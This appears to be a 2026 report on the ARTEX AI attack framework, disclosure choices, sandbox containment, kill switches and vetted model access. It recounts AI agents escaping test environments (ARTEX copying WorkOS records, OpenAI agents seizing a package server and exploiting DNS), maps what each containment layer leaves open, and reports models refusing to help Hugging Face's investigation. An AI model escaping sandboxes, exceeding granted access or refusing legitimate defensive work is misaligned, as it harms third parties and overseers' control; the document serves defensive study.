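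Closing the project didn't stop the attacks. VAPOR PANDA began using ARTEX nine days later. In November, Cox (2026) reported in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* on conversations with several people who were still offering it for anyone to download. Others sold a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. Late that month, Microsoft warned that North Korean and Chinese state groups had started using ARTEX (Help Net Security). Closing the project may have slowed the tool's improvement, but honest users also lost the original developer's support.

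The FBI issued its own warning about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the bureau thought the tool let even small groups run several campaigns at once and let people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The FBI considered ARTEX particularly good at finding supplier portals, old services and other systems that companies tend to protect less carefully than their main products.

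There is good evidence that small groups can do a lot of damage with ARTEX. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes a gang in South Korea that allegedly stole about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. Police arrested seven suspects. The claim about expertise is harder to check, because published accounts rarely describe how skilled the attackers were, and some of the best-documented users are experienced espionage groups.

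It is also unclear how many of these attacks would have happened without ARTEX. Attackers could have used PentAGI, HexStrike AI or CAIRN instead, and the suspect in the bank attacks also used Claude Code. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had built its own framework before ARTEX existed. Still, a free tool presumably saves time for a group that could build its own, and a less capable group may not have been able to build one.

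Defenders have used ARTEX too. WorkOS, which a researcher's ARTEX agent broke into by accident, now runs the tool against its own internet-facing systems. NebuSec, Tracebit, and Roh and colleagues could test their traps on the attackers' actual software because it was available. If Autumn-27 had given ARTEX only to approved testers, defenders would probably have faced fewer ARTEX attacks but had less opportunity to prepare for them.

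### When to publish and when to hold back

Open publication lets other researchers check results, which is especially important for decoys because much of the evidence comes from companies that sell them. To check a result, researchers need enough detail to rebuild the experiment. If a summary reports only a success rate, outsiders can't tell whether the targets were unusually easy or the agents were unusually susceptible to deception.

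Defenders also need to share what they learn, because few companies can study every new tool. After the FBI issued a warning that included technical signs of an ARTEX attack, iAfrica reported that a researcher using the name MalwareMustDie had released free detection rules. Attackers can read such rules and change their tools to avoid detection. But a company that had never heard of ARTEX gains more from the rules than it loses when some attackers adapt, as long as others keep using the easily detected default settings.

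Advocates of openness also argue that attackers will learn about weaknesses anyway. This is convincing for a weakness that attackers can find in their own logs or that several groups have already published, but less so for a long list of details that someone would otherwise have to collect. Rouxii's improvement came entirely from information in its instructions, and most criminals would probably rather copy such a list than compile one.

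The case for restraint is that attackers can easily reuse published work, while defenders respond slowly. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the US Army Cyber Institute argue that one person can deploy an offensive agent with little infrastructure, while automated defence requires testing, integration and coordination across an organisation. This is their judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits what happened with ARTEX. Even simple repairs, such as replacing an exposed password, can take years. Help Net Security cites a finding by the security company GitGuardian that about 64% of the valid passwords and keys it found exposed in 2022 still worked four years later.

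Restraint can also hurt defenders. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused to help Hugging Face investigate the intrusion into its systems. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor blamed White House restrictions for making American models harder to use for defence. Those restrictions concern access to models, but rules on publishing research could cause the same problem if they kept information from investigators while attackers got it elsewhere.

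Publishing details makes more sense when a maintainer can distribute a repair first, as with CAI, or when the defence doesn't depend on secrecy, as with short-lived passwords. It is better to withhold a detail if unskilled attackers could use it immediately, or if it would help attackers recognise a trap that works only while they don't. Withholding also makes more sense when the people at risk update their systems slowly, provided that the delay gives them a realistic chance to catch up.

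Friendly Fire shows how these conditions can conflict. Delaying publication would not have given users a safer version, because there was no patch to wait for. Users could, however, act on a warning immediately by keeping their agents away from untrusted code. That is a reason to publish the warning promptly, but a much weaker reason to publish everything needed to repeat the attack.

Nobody has measured whether this research has prevented more harm than it has caused. That would require estimating how many attacks ARTEX made possible and how many the published defences stopped, and neither number is directly observable. Researchers could more easily find out whether operators follow published repair advice. They could collect copies of ARTEX from before and after NebuSec published its findings on 28 November and compare how many keep their keys outside the container where the agent runs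 its commands.

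## How researchers contain their experiments and decide what to publish

Researchers who study attack agents have to run them, and a running agent may reach systems whose owners never agreed to a test. Technical barriers reduce that risk, but an accident in October 2026 shows what can happen when they fail. After an experiment, researchers also have to decide which code, data and findings to release.

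### The WorkOS breach

WorkOS sells login and user-management software to other companies. According to its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), a security researcher was running ARTEX on a cybersecurity benchmark when the agent escaped its test environment. On 25 October it got into an internal application that sales staff used to look up customers, and on 30 October it copied records in bulk. An employee then noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, and WorkOS cut the application off from the internet.

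The records came from WorkOS's sales and customer-support systems and included names, phone numbers, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and customers' Slack conversations. A few support messages contained the email addresses of customers' own users. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) warned that such details can make a fraudulent message look genuine, but reported no evidence that the agent had reached the company's production services.

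WorkOS replaced or revoked the credentials for connected services and restricted access to all its internal tools. When it began notifying customers on 2 November, it knew that the intruder had used an AI attack framework but did not yet know that the attack was an accident. Over the next three days, the researcher came forward and provided request details and timestamps, which WorkOS and an independent forensics firm matched to the company's logs.

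WorkOS lists four gaps in its protection. The application's API was open to the internet, and it accepted a predictable credential meant for programmers' own machines. Nothing limited how fast a client could request records, and monitoring missed the activity for five days. Closing the API to the internet would have kept the agent out even with the other three gaps.

menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* notes that nobody has published which barrier failed or how the researcher had set up the test, so other researchers can't check whether they have the same fault. The researcher probably wasn't watching outgoing traffic closely, since the agent contacted WorkOS on at least two days and the researcher came forward only after the public notice.

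### How the Gingerbread House study confined ARTEX

Roh and colleagues documented much more containment when they ran the same program. They targeted web applications with publicly known flaws and ran these applications in disposable containers on their own machine. All the passwords and secrets in them were fake.

ARTEX ran on internal networks with no direct connection to the internet. Its only way out was a proxy, a server that passes traffic on, which accepted connections only to the address of the DeepSeek service running the model. A monitoring program sent all other traffic to a dead end and logged each attempt. The researchers also switched off ARTEX's tools for searching and reading the web.

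Before each arm of the experiment, they checked that:

- ARTEX could reach its model, but only through the proxy
- ARTEX could reach its target
- ARTEX could not reach outside addresses
- blocked attempts appeared in the log.

The check on the log matters because an empty log could mean that the agent never tried to leave or that the logging had failed. The researchers repeated all four checks when they added a component to connect ARTEX's network to their router.

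Containment also protected the results, because an agent with web access might find a published attack instead of working one out, and would then look more capable than it was. In one undefended run, ARTEX broke into its target but had also tried to fetch material from an outside site. The barriers blocked the request, but the researchers still excluded the run.

Each layer deals with a different failure:

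| Layer | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable target | Harm to a real owner from the planned attack | Attacks on anything else within reach |
| Internal network | Direct connections to outside systems | Flaws in the container or in other machines on the network |
| One permitted route | Contact with other outside addresses | Misuse of the proxy or the model service |
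| Checks before each arm | Starting with a barrier missing | Unknown flaws, and faults that appear later |
| Log of blocked traffic | Failed escapes going unnoticed | Anything sent by the permitted route |

The permitted route needs particular care because an agent gains the reach of any permitted service it can take over, as GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face after taking over a package server. That server fetched material from the internet on request, whereas the proxy in the Gingerbread House study only passed connections to one address, so it gave ARTEX less to exploit. Researchers can remove the route by running the model on their own hardware, as the *Rouxii* team did, but this limits them to models they can download.

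Another weakness of containers is that they share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there could let an agent out. The Mantis team used virtual machines, which each run their own operating system and so separate an agent from the host more strongly. But a virtual machine with an open internet connection would not prevent an accident like the one at WorkOS. The separation isn't perfect either, since OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings of its own test agents.

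The network barriers also did not stop ARTEX from carrying records from one run to the next, which put the results at risk but not other people's computers. A fresh installation for each run would have prevented this carryover.

### OpenAI's containment measures

OpenAI changed how it contains its most capable ("frontier") models after the intrusion at Hugging Face. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a combination of training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring what they do. The intrusion had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

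The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits what the model can do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these barriers. If monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and stops the job automatically.

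OpenAI had another escape on 20 September. An agent being trained on a search task exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

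A system called Control Room lets researchers stop a research job faster. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that each job sends its identification number with every request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone orders a stop, the job loses access to output within 35 seconds. There is a delay because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output.

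An agent running 1,500 commands an hour, a speed that ARTEX can exceed, would run about 15 in 35 seconds and 3,750 in two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds begin only when the stop order arrives, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. In September, most of the delay came after the alarm, while the job was still running. An automatic stop removes that delay for events the software recognises, but a person still has to decide whether to stop an agent for less obvious behaviour.

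Control Room also stops only the model. CIOL notes that the rest of the job may keep running, and a program the agent had already installed on someone else's server would be unaffected. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

A small research group could get some of the same protection with few resources. In a set-up like that of the Gingerbread House, ARTEX needs the model to plan each step and can reach it only through the proxy. The program that logs blocked traffic could therefore stop ARTEX by closing the proxy whenever the agent tries to leave. Some of these stops would be unnecessary, but the researchers could restart the test once they knew why the agent had tried to leave.

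### Choosing what to release

Roh and colleagues plan to publish their 20 new test applications, the software for running the defence, the containment set-up, the decoy plans and the results of individual ARTEX runs. They are withholding the attacks they used to confirm that each application was vulnerable, along with the attacking agents' full transcripts and command logs, because these contain complete working attacks. They also won't redistribute ARTEX.

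This division seems sensible. Other researchers can use the containment set-up immediately, and criminals gain little from it. The decoy plans could teach attackers what to expect, but defenders can easily generate new ones.

Withholding the transcripts makes one result harder to check. To count the 30 planted secrets that ARTEX reported as genuine, the researchers had to judge whether each report expressed doubt. They did this in one pass with the help of a language model, and no second person classified the reports independently. Outsiders will be able to recalculate the total from the published classifications, but not check those classifications against the full reports. Showing the transcripts privately to a few independent researchers would help.

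Other teams have released more. The Mantis team published its code, and Pasquini and colleagues published both the code for *Say Shibboleth* and the agents that design new traps. Attackers can practise against the published traps, but the design agents help defenders replace traps that stop working.

A flaw in somebody else's software calls for a different approach, because its users are at risk until the maintainer fixes it. Researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, reporting the flaw privately and giving the maintainer time to prepare a fix before they publish. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 describes the process but sets no universal deadline. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles such reports, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, or earlier if attackers are already using the flaw.

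NebuSec fell well short of that practice when it reported the flaw in the source-code recovery program on the day it published its study, which left the maintainer no time to prepare. The harm depends on how much the study revealed, since researchers can announce a flaw without giving the details an attacker would need. NebuSec may have had a reason to delay the report, because a fix would have disabled one of its traps for ARTEX. But the delay would have left honest testers who used the same program exposed.

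According to SC Media, OpenAI reported the flaw in its package server to JFrog, the server's maker, which has released a patch. A patch protects only those who install it, and agents such as exploit_agent, which use patches to develop attacks on the old version, leave users less time to update. Maintainers may therefore need to get patches to the most exposed users before describing the flaw publicly.

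### Who gets access to capable models

AI companies limit how much their models will help with hacking, which can also obstruct legitimate research. Vetted access programmes relax these limits for people the company has approved. OpenAI's cyber defence programme, Daybreak, offers greater capabilities to approved defenders and researchers, 日本時事新聞 reports. Anthropic offers a special version of Claude to qualified security practitioners.

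Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* describes how researchers at the security company Hacktron used such access in July 2026. They had found a bug in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's discussion forum, and asked the special version of Claude Opus 4.8 to write an attack, which failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had written an attack that worked. It's unclear how much the special access helped, since the working attack came after Opus 5's release.

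The attack got the researchers into the forum's server, where they found login tokens that also worked on ChatGPT. Some belonged to OpenAI employees and gave the researchers a way to read the company's private code. To prove they had access, they proposed a harmless change to a documentation file. They say they stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data. Discourse fixed its flaw the day it learned of it, and OpenAI revoked the affected tokens.

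Vetting gives a company some confidence in the person using the model, but it doesn't show that the owner of each target has agreed to a test. Once Hacktron's attack had worked, the researchers largely decided for themselves how far to take it. A sensible condition of access would be that users get the owner's written permission before using an attack on a live system.

An intruder can also steal an approved researcher's access. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that someone misused METR's access to an AI company's model through a researcher's compromised personal server. METR did not pay for its use of the model, so no spending limit stopped the intruder. After noticing a large rise in usage, METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials, wiped the researcher's laptop and informed the AI company. Short-lived keys with usage limits would reduce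 the damage from such a theft.

The restrictions can exclude defenders who need help urgently, as Hugging Face found during its investigation. A company that might need vetted access during an intrusion should apply beforehand, because an approval that takes days would come too late. Independent researchers and small firms may also find it harder to prove their qualifications.

Approval for one model may not cover another. Tracebit had an exception for Opus 4.8, but safeguards still blocked its experiment on Fable. Attackers can avoid needing approval by using open-weight models with their safeguards removed. Restrictions still hinder attackers who want the strongest commercial models, so the case for vetted access depends on how far ahead those models are of open-weight ones.

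### Protecting innocent visitors

A defence against hostile agents can also affect ordinary users. In tests by Roh and colleagues, the router never confirmed their link-following program as an attacker in 117 runs, but it treated the program as a suspect in two. In both runs, the application's own broken links produced a burst of errors.

This is weaker reassurance than it may seem. If the router wrongly confirmed one visitor in a thousand, and the runs were independent, the chance of no mistakes in 117 runs would be:

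0.999^117 ≈ 89%

A site with 10,000 visitors a day would then send about ten of them to a fake application. The rate could be higher for real customers, who do more than follow links. The program also used a separate entrance from ARTEX, so the test did not show whether the router could tell a customer from an attacker with the same network address.

Roh and colleagues advise operators to expect some mistakes and keep a way to release a redirected client, which their own router lacked. A company could also start by only recording which clients the router would redirect, so that staff can review those cases before switching on redirection. An operator can apologise to a misdirected customer and recover the order, but the effects of code run on the customer's computer are much harder to undo. This is a reason to avoid traps that run such code, even apart from the law on hacking back.

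### Handling stolen data

Researchers who investigate real attacks may end up holding data stolen from the victims. SC Media reports that analysts automatically collected 510 of the 544 objects that OpenAI's agents had left in public repositories. The collection included files stolen during the intrusion, with most of their contents intact. Automatic collection can bring in private material before anyone has looked at it.

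Researchers can limit further harm by encrypting such files, restricting who can open them and deleting what they don't need. If the files contain passwords or keys, researchers should tell the owner or the service provider immediately, without trying the credentials first.

The researcher in the WorkOS case confirmed deleting the customer data and not sharing it, but nobody can fully prove that no copy remains. ARTEX also sends its results to its language model, so if an outside company ran that model, some of the customer records probably reached that company's servers. A researcher in this position needs to ask the company to delete its copies.

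Deleting everything would be a mistake, however. WorkOS could confirm what had happened because the researcher still had timestamps and details of the agent's requests. Researchers can store the record of an agent's actions separately from the data it retrieves, so that they can delete the data and still keep the evidence.
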